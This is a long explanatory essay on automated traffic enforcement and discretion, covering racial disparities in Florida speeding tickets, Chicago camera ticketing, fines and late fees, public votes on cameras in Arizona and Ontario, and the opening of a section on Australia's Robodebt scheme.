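In Florida, a driver ticketed for 10 mph over the speed limit pays about $75 more than one ticketed for 9 over. State troopers usually know a driver's speed before they stop the car, but they can write a lower speed on the ticket. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2018) examined 1.1 million speeding tickets that the Florida Highway Patrol issued between 2005 and 2015. More than 30% of the patrol's tickets were for exactly 9 mph over, and fewer than 1% were for 8 or 10 over, according to the two economists' EconoFact summary, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021).

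The spike in tickets at 9 over must come from troopers who stopped faster drivers and wrote down 9. If drivers were aiming for 9 over to avoid the larger fine, every trooper would record the same spike, but about a third of troopers almost never wrote a ticket for that speed.

A ticket records only the speed the trooper chose to write, so tickets alone don't show whether minority drivers got fewer discounts because they were going faster. The strict troopers write down the speed they measure, and Goncalves and Mello found that they stopped much the same kinds of drivers as lenient troopers working at the same times and places. Their tickets therefore show roughly how fast stopped drivers in general were going. Minority drivers averaged 1.5 mph faster than white drivers, but only 0.4 mph faster among similar drivers in the same county.

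The difference in leniency was larger. White drivers got 34% of their tickets for going 9 mph over the limit, while minority drivers got 25% of theirs for that speed. Part of this gap arose because the strictest troopers tended to work in counties with many minority drivers. But even at the same time and place, lenient troopers were about six percentage points more likely to give the discount to white drivers than to minority drivers, on a base of 45%.

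In the published version of their paper, Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimate that 42% of troopers discriminated. Because so many did, dismissing the worst 5% would hardly change the overall gap. Reassigning troopers would reduce it more. In a simulation that sent the most lenient troopers to the counties with the most minority drivers, the statewide gap almost disappeared. A police force could try this without buying cameras, but a minority driver stopped by a biased trooper would still be less likely than a white driver to get a discount.

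Hiring different officers is a less dependable remedy. Minority and female troopers in Florida discriminated less than their colleagues, but in Boston, *Speed Discounting and Racial Disparities* found that minority officers were harsher on all motorists, especially minority motorists.

### Lyft drivers at the same speed

The trooper data include only drivers who received a ticket, which can hide bias in the decision to stop a car. Suppose officers stop minority drivers at 10 mph over the limit but white drivers only at 20 over. The white drivers they stop will be going faster and will probably pay larger fines, so a comparison of fines could make the police look biased against white people. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a basic limitation of earlier research.

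To avoid it, researchers need to know how people drive when no officer stops them. The same team got this information from Lyft, a ride-hailing company whose drivers' phones report their position every ten seconds. A car that travels 300 metres between two reports is averaging about 67 mph. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), published in *Science*, covers 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. The researchers used licence numbers and the time of each stop to match the location data to state records of speeding tickets, then compared drivers travelling at the same speed in similar circumstances.

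Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket for the same driving, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. These estimates group all minority drivers together, so they do not show whether police treated Black and Hispanic drivers differently from each other.

The sample of drivers is huge but produced only about 1,400 tickets, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Lyft drivers have a financial reason to avoid violations, and they speed less than other people. The researchers had to infer most drivers' race with a model that used profile photographs, names and home locations. They trained it on the 46% of drivers who had stated their race when they registered to vote.

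The team attributes the gap to animus, because white and minority drivers had similar rates of accidents and repeat offences. The similar rates are good evidence that officers weren't targeting a more dangerous group, but weaker evidence of animus, since nobody observed what the officers were thinking and an officer may treat people differently without realising it.

The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compares speeding stops in ten American cities with how much people drove and sped in each police beat. On average, police made somewhat more stops in areas with more non-white residents than driving and speeding there would predict. The effect was strong in Mesa, Arizona, but reversed in Houston, where enforcement was heavier in whiter areas.

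### Does leniency make people drive worse?

An unequal discount might still be useful if officers gave it to drivers who would slow down anyway. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, tested this with almost 1.7 million Florida tickets. They compared drivers ticketed by strict and lenient troopers on the same beats and shifts, because whether a driver got the discount depended a good deal on which trooper happened to make the stop.

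A fine $125 higher cut the chance of another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points, and cut repeat speeding by about 8.5%. Crashes also fell slightly, though that result is less certain. The effect on offending had faded after a year. Doubling a fine would reduce repeat speeding by only about 13%, which is consistent with the weak effect of fine size in Fresno.

If every trooper had written down the true speed, reoffending would have fallen by an estimated 2.2%. About half of that reduction is due to which drivers the troopers spared. Troopers tended to give full fines to the people most likely to offend again, but those people responded less to a larger fine than the drivers who got discounts would have. Punishing the worst drivers hardest wasn't the best way to prevent offences, though most people would probably call it fair, and Goncalves and Mello do not claim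 that the troopers were wrong to do it.

Troopers may also have reduced some fines out of self-interest, to avoid going to court. A driver given the full fine was about 40% more likely to contest the ticket, and the trooper was then expected to attend the hearing.

So removing this form of discretion would have made the roads slightly safer and ended the unequal discounts, but about a third of ticketed drivers would have faced larger fines. A legislature could avoid that increase by lowering the fines at the same time. The study can't show whether cameras would do better than troopers overall, because it includes only drivers whom an officer had already stopped and ticketed.

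### Who gets stopped and who gets photographed in Chicago

Chicago has both speed cameras and police who make a great many traffic stops, so the two can be compared directly. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used phone location data to estimate the racial make-up of the drivers on each road, then compared it with the racial make-up of those stopped by police and those ticketed by cameras there.

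Levinson (2024), one of the researchers, reports in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of camera tickets but made up about 70% of police stops. A Black driver there was thus about 1.2 times as likely as other drivers to get a camera ticket (54 to 46) and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police (70 to 30). Where half the drivers were white, white drivers received about half the camera tickets but made up less than a fifth of police stops.

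This compares the drivers police stop with everyone on the road, and people of different races may not speed equally often. But a speed camera catches nearly everyone over its threshold, so it gives a rough measure of who speeds. If Black drivers commit about 54% of the speeding on a road, speeding cannot explain why they account for 70% of the stops. Police make some stops for other moving violations, though, which a speed camera does not measure.

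Nobody has explained the small excess in camera tickets. Nebiyou Tilahun, another of the researchers, suggests in the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* that a factor such as drivers' age may explain it. The true excess could also be larger. Police reports record a driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers had only the neighbourhood to which the city posted the ticket. If Black residents of mixed neighbourhoods got more tickets than their neighbours, this method would underestimate the excess.

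Levinson calls the cameras "equal opportunity ticketers". But Joh's case for automation also required police to give up the stops that machines made unnecessary. In Chicago, Levinson reports, traffic stops instead rose from fewer than 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023, while the cameras were running. More than half of the 2023 stops concerned number plates, registration or equipment, which speed cameras do not check. Black drivers in Chicago therefore received camera tickets in addition to being stopped by police.

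### Twice as many tickets per household

A 2022 analysis of Chicago's camera tickets by the news organisation ProPublica seems to contradict all this. From 2015 to 2019, the city ticketed households in mostly Black or mostly Hispanic ZIP codes about twice as often as households in mostly white ones. Households in Black areas got about four tickets each, those in Hispanic areas more than three, and those in white areas fewer than two.

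Xu and colleagues compared the number of tickets with the number of drivers on a particular road, while ProPublica compared it with the number of households in a particular neighbourhood. Even if a camera treats everyone who passes it alike, residents of some neighbourhoods may get more tickets because they pass more cameras, or pass them on faster roads.

In an invented example, the residents of each of two neighbourhoods make 100,000 trips past cameras. A camera on a wide road tickets 20 of every 10,000 cars, and one on a narrow street tickets 2. Both cameras treat the two groups identically.

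| | Trips on the wide road | Trips on the narrow street | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 80,000 | 20,000 | 160 + 4 = 164 |
| Neighbourhood B | 35,000 | 65,000 | 70 + 13 = 83 |

A receives twice as many tickets as B, but a study of the wide road alone would find no disparity, because residents of A make 70% of the trips on that road and get 70% of its tickets.

Real cameras differ by far more than this. ProPublica's reporters visited two on roads with a 30 mph limit. One is on West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood, beside a steel plant and a busy four-lane road with a pavement on only one side. The other is on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, where the road has two lanes and drivers must steer around a pedestrian island. In 2020, the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five. The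 transport researcher Jesus Barajas told ProPublica that people will drive at 50 mph if a road feels like a highway.

Road width may not be the main reason for the disparity, and two extreme cameras don't prove a citywide pattern. Streetsblog Chicago's *Road widths aren’t to blame for Chicago’s racial disparities in speed cam ticketing* (2022) counted the lanes at all 160 speed cameras and found that those in Black areas were more likely than others to be on two-lane streets. But the number of lanes is only one feature of a road. Sutton and Tilahun's study for the city, *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (2022), found that speed cameras issued more tickets per car where there were fewer people and fewer streets nearby. Black neighbourhoods in Chicago are much less dense than white ones, so drivers there see fewer pedestrians and have fewer other reasons to slow down.

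The location of red-light cameras made a clearer difference. Cameras within 350 feet of a freeway were 13% of the total but issued 32% of the tickets. The next table shows how camera sites varied by neighbourhood.

| Majority group in the area | Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway | Speed cameras in school zones | Speed cameras on two-lane streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 21% | 33% | 51% |
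| Hispanic | 8% | 71% | 44% |
| White (first two columns include other areas) | 10% | 36% | 33% |

Speed cameras in Hispanic areas issued fewer tickets than others, which may be partly because a high share of them are near schools. School cameras run only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on school days, while cameras near parks run from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day.

After adjusting for differences like these, Sutton and Tilahun found no clear difference in tickets per passing car between cameras in Black and white areas. This is more reassuring about the devices than about the programme. Adjusting for freeways, for example, means comparing the cameras as if the same share stood near freeways in both kinds of area, when the actual shares differ.

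Driving habits probably account for much of the rest. Households with more jobs and more children got more tickets, as did areas with fewer chain grocery stores, presumably because people there had to drive further. In 2020, when fewer Black residents could work from home, households in Black areas received more than three times as many tickets as those in white areas. Sutton and Tilahun did not know how far anyone drove or by which routes, but even after they roughly adjusted for travel, Black areas had higher ticket rates.

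Someone doing 41 mph on West 127th Street is still speeding, and a 2017 city report found that Black Chicagoans died in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents. Removing the cameras could harm the same neighbourhoods that get the most tickets. A better road would help with both crashes and tickets, as the mayor's policy chief, Dan Lurie, admitted to ProPublica. But the city would have to pay to rebuild it, while cameras on badly designed roads bring in revenue.

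### The same fine at different prices

A Chicago ticket for running a red light, or for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, costs $100. Late penalties can raise that to $244. Residents of low-income areas incurred late fees on 46% of their tickets, compared with 17% in upper-income areas. If every late ticket reached the maximum, the average $100 ticket would cost about $166 in a low-income area, a third more than the $124 it would cost in an upper-income one.

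The fines also burden some households more than others. In a few majority-Black areas, households paid as much as 1.5% of their income in camera fines and fees over four years, about four times the average for the city's neighbourhoods. People in upper-income areas received more than 500,000 tickets in the same period, but Sutton and Tilahun think the fines had little effect on them.

Police bias cannot explain any of this, because no officer chose whom to fine. The gap grew after the cameras recorded the violations, as unpaid fines doubled and the city began to collect them. Testing only the cameras for fairness would miss this growth.

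### One setting for a whole city

Chicago's rules have long set a $35 fine for driving 6 to 10 mph over the limit, but until March 2021 the city ticketed only drivers going at least 10 over. It then lowered the threshold to 6, which required no new cameras. After the change, a driver doing 36 on a 30 mph road could get a ticket.

Police discretion is much harder to change that quickly. Florida law also allows fines from 6 mph over the limit, but Goncalves and Mello found few signs that troopers stopped people for less than 10 mph over. To make the same change, the state would have had to persuade about 1,500 troopers, many of whom might have ignored the request. Bovens and Zouridis saw this power to change enforcement quickly passing to system designers, although in the city's case elected politicians used it openly, as part of the budget.

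They did so knowing about the disparities, since Sutton and Tilahun had shared early findings with the city in April 2020, six months before Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed the lower threshold. Her office cited a sharp rise in traffic deaths, while critics suspected she wanted the revenue. ProPublica found that the racial gap persisted after the change.

One of the drivers affected was Rodney Perry, a 28-year-old who had left his job to start a marketing business and drove past more cameras as a result. In 2021 he received eight speeding tickets, five of them for going 6 or 7 mph over the limit. Those five cost $175 if paid on time and $425 if not. With three red-light tickets added, his debt grew to more than $700. He tried to join a payment plan online but couldn't work out how, and the city clamped his car.

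Chicago's threshold is not extreme. Police in Britain normally start to act at 35 mph on a 30 mph road, which is slightly stricter. By July 2022 some Chicago council members wanted to go back to 10 mph over the limit, to relieve poor drivers. Streetsblog Chicago, which favours the cameras, objected that this would in effect legalise driving at 39 mph in a 30 zone, and wrote that recent ticket data showed drivers slowing down under the stricter rule. Perry's trouble came at least as much from late fees and repeated tickets as from the threshold, and the city could change those without letting anyone drive faster.

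### What can replace an officer's discretion?

A camera issues the same ticket for a harmless breach as for a dangerous one if both cross the same threshold. The speed camera on West 127th Street is there because a bicycle trail crosses the road, and the law allows speed cameras near parks. ProPublica's reporters watched the trail for about half an hour on a bright October morning and saw no cyclists. An officer might decide that 37 mph on that road deserved only a warning, but the camera issues the same ticket as it would beside a full playground.

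Some of this rigidity comes from crude rules rather than from the machine. Chicago charges $100 for driving straight through a red light and the same for failing to stop completely before a permitted right turn, although the first is much more likely to kill someone. Sutton and Tilahun recommend basing the fine on the type of movement, or on whether pedestrians or cyclists were present. School cameras already work this way. They operate only during limited hours, so nobody has to decide whether to excuse a driver who passes an empty school at midnight.

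Warnings are the closest substitute for the discount that Florida troopers give some drivers. Chicago sends a vehicle's owner a warning instead of a fine for the first speeding violation caught on camera, but red-light violations carry a fine from the first offense. About 622,000 of the roughly three million camera tickets that went to city residents between 2016 and 2019 were warnings. Unlike the Florida discount, the warning does not depend on the driver's race or manner, or on whether the officer dislikes going to court. It also does not depend on how far over the limit the driver was going, although that would be a useful distinction. A first offender at 60 mph in a 30 mph zone gets the same warning as one at 41.

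Nobody seems to know how well the warnings work. About 48% of ticketed vehicles had only one violation in four years, counting warnings. That might be because one letter was enough for many people, or equally because they rarely drove past a camera. Sutton and Tilahun list the question for further study. A city could answer it by randomly sending some first offenders a small fine instead of a warning and comparing how often each group reoffended.

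A flat fine is a heavier burden on poorer drivers, and income-based fines can reduce that difference in a way that an officer at the roadside rarely could. In April 2022 Chicago launched a scheme that halves fines for residents who earn less than $41,000, with a higher limit for larger households, and forgives some old debt. The $35 ticket becomes $17.50. Some of the difference in burden remains. A $100 fine takes five times as large a share of a $30,000 income as of a $150,000 income, and if the lower earner pays $50 instead, the share is still two and a half times as large.

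There is little evidence on whether the scheme has changed payment or driving, but Fresno's trial suggests that smaller fines need not weaken deterrence much where drivers are likely to be caught. Low take-up may be the bigger problem, because a discount that people must apply for will miss some of those who need it most, as Perry's failed attempt at a payment plan suggests. A cap on late fees, which Sutton and Tilahun also recommend, would apply to everyone automatically.

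Even with listed exemptions, such as making way for an ambulance, somebody needs the power to forgive violations in unforeseen cases. Illinois already requires people to review every camera case, and in 2019 only 28% of speed-camera events and 31% of red-light events ended as enforceable violations. But those reviewers decide whether a violation took place, not whether to excuse it.

Giving them that second job would bring back the risk of favouritism, but the risk would be easier to control in an office than on a highway. The office could record the measured speed, the excuse and the decision together, and could keep the driver's name and address from the reviewer. Goncalves and Mello found that a trooper's first 100 tickets were enough for a useful early estimate of bias, even though the data lacked true speeds. A city with the true speeds on file could run the same check on its reviewers'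 waivers.

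## Votes, surveys and sabotage: when the public accepts or rejects cameras

Surveys usually find that most Americans support traffic cameras, but cameras nearly always lose when put to a local vote. They lost 39 of 43 elections, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. That figure matches the first 43 entries in *List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras* (2025), maintained by TheNewspaper.com, a website hostile to cameras. By November 2025 the list included 46 contests, 42 of which cameras had lost. In 25 contests, more than 60% of voters opposed the cameras.

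Surveys, by contrast, have found majority support for cameras. In early 2011, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) interviewed more than 3,000 drivers in 14 large cities that had used red-light cameras for years. Two-thirds were in favour, according to IIHS's *Most drivers favor red light cameras* (2011), and support fell below half only in Long Beach, California. Insurers fund the institute and gain from fewer crashes, but other pollsters have found majorities too. The Arizona Auditor General's *Department of Public Safety—Photo Enforcement Program* (2010) cites a January 2009 survey of 500 Arizona voters in which 61% supported speed cameras on city freeways.

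### Why surveys and ballots disagree

Part of the explanation is where the votes take place. The 46 contests cover 40 towns and cities, while several hundred American communities have run cameras, most without a vote. Opponents usually have to collect signatures to put an initiative on the ballot, so the list probably overrepresents places where they were already well organised.

This can't explain the difference in Houston, where the vote and the survey covered the same city. In November 2010, 53% of Houston voters rejected red-light cameras. Within five months, IIHS interviewed 300 Houston drivers and found that 57% favoured them. If the other 43% were all opponents, and nobody had changed their mind, opponents must have been about one and a half times as likely to vote as supporters. But the survey had a margin of error of 6 percentage points. If true support was 51%, the bottom of that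 range, opponents needed to be only about 16% more likely to vote.

The Houston figures only partly support the common suggestion that opponents feel more strongly than supporters do. Strong opposition was higher there than in the other cities (28% compared with 18%), but 45% of Houston drivers strongly favoured the cameras. Opponents may have run a better campaign, or some drivers may have missed the cameras once the city had removed them.

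Turnout probably matters too. Cameras won two of the eight contests held on the day of a presidential election, when more people vote, and only two of the other 38. These numbers are too small to prove much.

Support for speed cameras depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. A 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA found that only 46% of drivers supported them on residential streets. When the AAA Foundation later asked more than 16,000 drivers about places with a high potential for speed-related crashes, nearly three in four were in favour (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026, *Attitudes Toward Speeding*). A driver could consistently support cameras in those places but not on residential streets.

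| What people were asked to support | Who and when | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Photo enforcement in general | Arizona, 2007 | 72% |
| Cameras to catch speeders on city streets | Arizona, 2009 | 67% |
| Cameras to catch speeders on city freeways | Arizona, 2009 | 61% |
| Red-light cameras | 14 US cities, 2011 | Two-thirds |
| Cameras for illegal right turns on red | 14 US cities, 2011 | 41% |
| Speed cameras on residential streets | US, 2025 | 46% |
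| Cameras where speed-related crashes are likely | US, 2026 | Nearly 75% |

Many people's views also change easily. Delbosc, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *Do Perceptions of Speeding Act as a Barrier to Automated Speed Enforcement*, asked American adults whether they would vote for speed cameras. Some of them, chosen at random, first saw a message about the dangers of speeding, which increased support, especially among people without extreme views. In a survey of 1,500 people reported by Streetsblog (2022), support rose when the questions presented cameras as a matter of racial justice. A campaign against cameras could presumably move the same people the other way.

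Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. In the 2009 Arizona survey, most respondents supported photo enforcement, but 55% thought most Arizonans opposed it. An official who makes the same mistake may drop a popular programme because of a few angry calls. Fresno's council halted its water fines although fewer than one household in 100 complained in a typical month.

### Arizona's freeway cameras, 2008–2010

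Arizona's Department of Public Safety started using speed cameras on the state's highways in October 2008. By the end of 2009 it had 36 fixed and 40 mobile cameras, making the programme one of the most extensive in the country. Drivers caught going at least 11 mph over the limit got a ticket. The usual fine was $181.50, and ordinary drivers got no licence points. The Auditor General's review gives the results for the first year.

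| First year of the programme | Number |
|---|---|
| Detections | Nearly 1.7 million |
| Detections rejected, mostly for unclear pictures | More than 785,000 |
| Payable notices sent | Almost 653,000 |
| Notices paid | About 246,000 (38%) |
| Drivers who ignored the citation that followed | Nearly 184,000 |
| Those whom a process server then reached | Almost 34,000 (18%) |

Drivers ignored about 28% of payable notices. Other notices went unpaid because the recipient named another driver, asked for a hearing or still had a case in court.

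Arizona held the driver responsible, and a driver had no legal duty to answer the first letter. After 60 days without a reply, the state sent a citation. If the driver ignored that too, a process server had to deliver it to the driver's home within 90 days, or the case lapsed. At the first year's rate, someone who ignored everything had an 18% chance of paying the fine plus a $40 delivery fee. On average, ignoring everything cost about $40, compared with $181.50 for paying at once. A driver who ignored a hand-delivered citation risked losing their licence, but most cases never reached that stage. By the end of 2009, more than 50 people had between 15 and 68 active citations each.

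The payment rate never recovered. Reason's *Where Radar Cameras Fear To Tread* quotes a final count of 432,367 paid tickets out of 1,109,035, or 39%.

The governor's budget expected $90 million from the programme's first year, but the programme raised $37 million. Revenue fell short because fines went unpaid, the state installed fewer cameras than planned, and drivers slowed down. Two cameras on State Route 51 together recorded more than 44,000 violations in November 2008 but about 5,000 in September 2009.

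Arizona couldn't show that the cameras had prevented crashes. Crashes had fallen since the programme began, but they had been falling before it too. Insurance Journal's *Arizona Can’t Tell Yet Whether Speed Enforcement Cameras Improve Safety* (2010) reports that the transport department cancelled its study because it had wrongly assumed that it had yearly traffic figures, when it counted traffic only every three years. The department could have fixed this cheaply before the cameras went up.

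Hostility to the cameras may have led to violence as well as unpaid fines. In April 2009, someone killed the operator of a mobile camera, and the contractor withdrew the mobile units until it could run them without staff.

Governor Jan Brewer, whose predecessor had launched Arizona's freeway speed-camera programme, then let the contract with Redflex expire without a public vote. The cameras were due to be switched off on 16 July 2010, according to American City & County's *Arizona to do away with speed cameras on state freeways*.

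In November 2026, 61% of Arizona voters approved Proposition 319, which stops cities from adding traffic cameras and requires those with existing programmes to ask their own voters whether to keep them (The Phoenix Focal, *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras*, 2026). Republicans had supported the measure and Democrats had opposed it in a Senate committee (Axios, *Capitol Roundup*, 2026). But in the same election, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of the legislature (Fischer, *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures*, 2026). Dislike of cameras therefore probably extends well beyond Republican voters.

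Drivers in the state still commonly ignore tickets. Phoenix had issued 65,371 citations from its revived speed cameras by 30 July 2026, and drivers had paid about one in ten, according to The Copper Courier's *How much do Phoenix speed camera tickets cost you?*. Some of those tickets were only days or weeks old, so the share paid will probably rise.

### Ontario's ban

Ontario's government announced on 25 September 2025 that it would ban municipal speed cameras, saying too many cities were using them as "a cash grab" (Michael Kerzner MPP's *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras*, 2025). Premier Doug Ford said voters had elected his party on its platform, but its platform for the February election had promised to focus cameras on school and safety zones and to be more open about camera locations (CP24, 2025). The ban took effect on 14 November, along with a C$210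 million fund for physical traffic calming (The Safety Mag's *Municipal speed cameras banned in Ontario*).

The backlash followed a rapid expansion. Toronto doubled its cameras from 75 to 150 in early 2025, and the 150 cameras issued 94,243 tickets in their first month, according to City of Toronto figures. In a survey of drivers across the province by the motoring association CAA, 23% had received a camera ticket, up from 17% in 2024, Exeter Today reports.

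Some opponents attacked the cameras. Vandals cut down the one on Toronto's Parkside Drive seven times in less than a year, according to Toronto Life. The attacks show that a few people were determined, but not how many agreed with them, since one person with a saw can disable a camera. A residents' group on the same street wants the camera back.

The cities that lost their cameras have kept measuring speeds. Drivers sped up at nearly all the Toronto sites staff checked, and the increase was large. The next table adds together two speed bands from the City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026).

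| Speed limit (km/h) | Sites | At least 11 km/h over, with cameras | At least 11 km/h over, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40 | 53 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 or more | 38 | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 2.0% | 8.1% |

The city compared each site only with itself, so other changes may have contributed, but they are unlikely to have quadrupled serious speeding within a few months. On Parkside Drive, where the limit is 40 km/h, the number of vehicles going at least 60 was up by more than 500% in July 2026, according to *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* (Wilson, 2026). That figure was put forward by campaigners for the camera, who have an interest in publicising the worst street.

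The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025. Wilson (2026), in *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent*, compares this with lower numbers of deaths in the same months of the three previous years. The city's own table includes one earlier year, when the cameras were running and Toronto also had 25 fatal collisions in the same six months. City staff rightly say they need more time to measure any effect.

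### Programmes that lasted

New York City has used red-light cameras since the 1990s and later added speed cameras near schools and cameras on buses. NYU's *Automated traffic enforcement is more popular than you think* reports that the school-zone cameras reduced crashes by 14% and speeding tickets by 75%.

New York's school cameras have a more obvious purpose to the public than Arizona's freeway cameras, since a driver on an open freeway may see no danger. Some of New York's penalties are also meant to start gently, with a warning period in each new bus-camera zone and a first bus-lane fine less than a third of Arizona's speeding fine. New York could also point to a measured fall in crashes, while Arizona's transport department had made it impossible for itself to show one.

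None of this guarantees that cameras will stay. More than 90% of Toronto's first cameras were next to schools, and the city could cite research showing that they reduced speeding. The province removed them because it had the power to and its premier wanted them gone. The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed* (2026) reports that 22 mayors and other municipal officials signed a letter about the ban to the provincial government on 2 October 2025, but the ban went ahead.

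Heavy ticketing does not always ruin support either. Washington, D.C. issued more than 580,000 speed-camera tickets in 2013, about seven times as many as its police officers wrote. In 2011, 78% of drivers there supported red-light cameras, the highest figure in the 14 cities.

IIHS reports approval of 62% to 77% for speed cameras in communities that use them "effectively". It advises cities to be open about their programmes and to expect revenue to fall. The advice is sensible, but the approval figures are weak evidence for it, because a programme that people hated might not have counted as effective.

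Results can also differ between votes in the same city. In Longview, Washington, 59% of voters opposed red-light and speed cameras in 2011. A year later, only 40% opposed cameras in a vote on speed cameras alone. Voters may have preferred the narrower programme, although the second vote also coincided with a presidential election.

### What do opponents object to?

When IIHS asked opponents in the 14 cities for their reasons, 26% said cameras make mistakes and another 26% said they are about money. Fewer said cameras cause crashes (19%) or invade privacy (17%). People do not always know or admit why they dislike something, so it helps to compare their stated reasons with what happened.

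The public has good reason to suspect that cameras are used to make money. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law reports that some camera companies have taken as much as half of each fine, and that contracts can set the length of a yellow light or penalise a city for waiving too many tickets. A company that takes a share of each fine profits from a short yellow, which turns careful drivers into violators. Arizona paid its contractor only for tickets that drivers paid. The legislature set aside about $20.4 million for the company in the first budget year, but the company received only $4.6 million.

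A city can come to depend on fines even when it spends them well. Toronto used camera revenue to pay for its school crossing guards, which cost C$31.2 million, and for 18 traffic officers. After the ban, the city council asked the province to cover those costs.

If money were the only problem, governments could solve it without removing cameras. Ontario, for example, could have taken the fines away from the cities or capped them. Hostility also doesn't seem to depend on how much a city earns. Cleveland's cameras raised nearly $6 million a year, about 1% of the city's budget, according to IEEE Spectrum, but 77.5% of voters rejected them in 2014.

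Ticketing errors give opponents good examples, but they have not reliably ended camera programmes. In 2014, the Chicago Tribune found that the city's red-light cameras had wrongly ticketed thousands of drivers over seven years. Chicago kept its cameras and later made its speed cameras stricter. In Ontario, the government based its case against cameras on cost rather than accuracy.

**Loss of leniency.** Surveys better support the explanation that drivers dislike cameras because cameras make no allowances. In the 14 cities, nearly a fifth of drivers favoured red-light cameras but opposed using them for illegal right turns, an offence that many people regard as minor. Steinbach and colleagues found that drivers typically expect enforcement to begin 10 to 12 mph over the limit, and that 49% think it safer to keep up with traffic than to obey the limit. In the same survey, 88% supported putting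 more police on dangerous roads, well above the share who supported cameras. Drivers may prefer officers because officers can listen to an excuse, though they may also value a visible patrol for other reasons.

An American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article says cameras remove the "play in the system". It gives the example of the writer's friend, who pulled forward into a junction to let an emergency vehicle pass and got a red-light ticket a week later. Arizona's freeway cameras left plenty of leeway, but people still resented them. They ticketed only drivers at least 11 mph over the limit, which is about where drivers expect enforcement to start. A generous tolerance may be necessary for public acceptance, but it is not enough.

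Few opponents gave privacy as a reason in 2011, but it may matter more now that cameras can read and store number plates. In the official arguments for Proposition 319, one Phoenix resident called the devices "predatory, for-profit spy cameras" (Arizona Secretary of State's *Proposition 319*, 2026). In Houston, however, people apparently tolerated surveillance by police drones until it might lead to a ticket. According to the ACLU's article, support for the drone programme there collapsed after a senior official said that drones could be used for traffic enforcement.

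**Dislike of being caught.** Cameras recorded vehicles registered to Ontario's cabinet ministers speeding 23 times, with more than C$3,300 in fines, according to a news report read out in the provincial legislature (Hansard, 2025). An opposition member suggested that this explained the province's camera ban, but that is hard to prove.

The best evidence comes from Arizona's 2009 survey, in which 55% of people who had received a camera ticket wanted the state to keep using speed cameras, compared with 63% of everyone interviewed. A ticket may make people less favourable, but if every Arizonan had received one and reacted in the same way, a majority would still have supported the cameras. Personal grievance alone therefore can't explain a 61% vote against them. However, the survey took place only three months into the freeway programme, and repeated tickets may change people's minds more than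 a first one does.

The reasons probably reinforce one another. A driver ticketed for a slow right turn at an empty junction is likely to wonder why anyone would enforce such a rule, and can easily conclude that the city wants the money. More accurate cameras would not address that driver's complaint, but a lower fine or a warning might.

### Approval and legitimacy

Legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to enforce a rule and does so fairly. Support for cameras is related but different, since someone may support them because they slow traffic and still think the city treats ticketed drivers badly. In its survey, the IIHS came closer to measuring perceived fairness when it asked drivers who had received a red-light ticket whether they deserved it. About half said yes, which is much less reassuring than two-thirds support, even though some of the others were no doubt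 guilty.

Unpaid fines are no better as a measure of public acceptance. Some Arizona drivers ignored their fines because they rejected the state's authority, but even a driver who thought the system perfectly fair could save about $140 on average by ignoring the letters. The state's 38% payment rate therefore doesn't show how many people objected. To find out whether people accept its penalties, a state has to make them harder to avoid or ask people directly.

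A referendum has an authority that no survey has. A city that loses one should switch off its cameras even if they save lives, because its residents are entitled to decide how the city enforces its rules. But the result shows little about what they would accept instead. A voter who would accept cameras only outside schools has to vote the same way as one who wants no cameras anywhere. When baseball players and coaches could choose among three systems, most picked the one that combined umpires with a machine, a preference that a yes-or-no ballot would not have shown.

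A majority vote also can't settle whether a programme is fair to everyone. If most of a city's tickets go to a few neighbourhoods, voters elsewhere can approve the cameras while getting few of the tickets themselves. Voters can also remove cameras that protect children who are too young to vote.

Arizona may soon provide better evidence of whether the public accepts cameras. Cities there that use them will have to hold a vote on whether to keep them, probably in November 2027, and then every ten years if the programmes continue. Most past votes were held because somebody forced one. The Arizona votes should also include cities where nobody had organised against the cameras, unless officials switch the cameras off first to avoid a vote.

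## Case reports: automated penalties in welfare and on online platforms

A speed camera measures what the law forbids, but many other automated systems can't, so they infer a breach from records collected for another purpose. Welfare agencies in Australia and the United States have done this with wage records, and online platforms do it with people's posts and messages. The penalties can be many times larger than a speeding fine, and in welfare they fall on people with little money.

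### Robodebt: how an average became a debt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. The system used division and subtraction, not AI. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the system spread this income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

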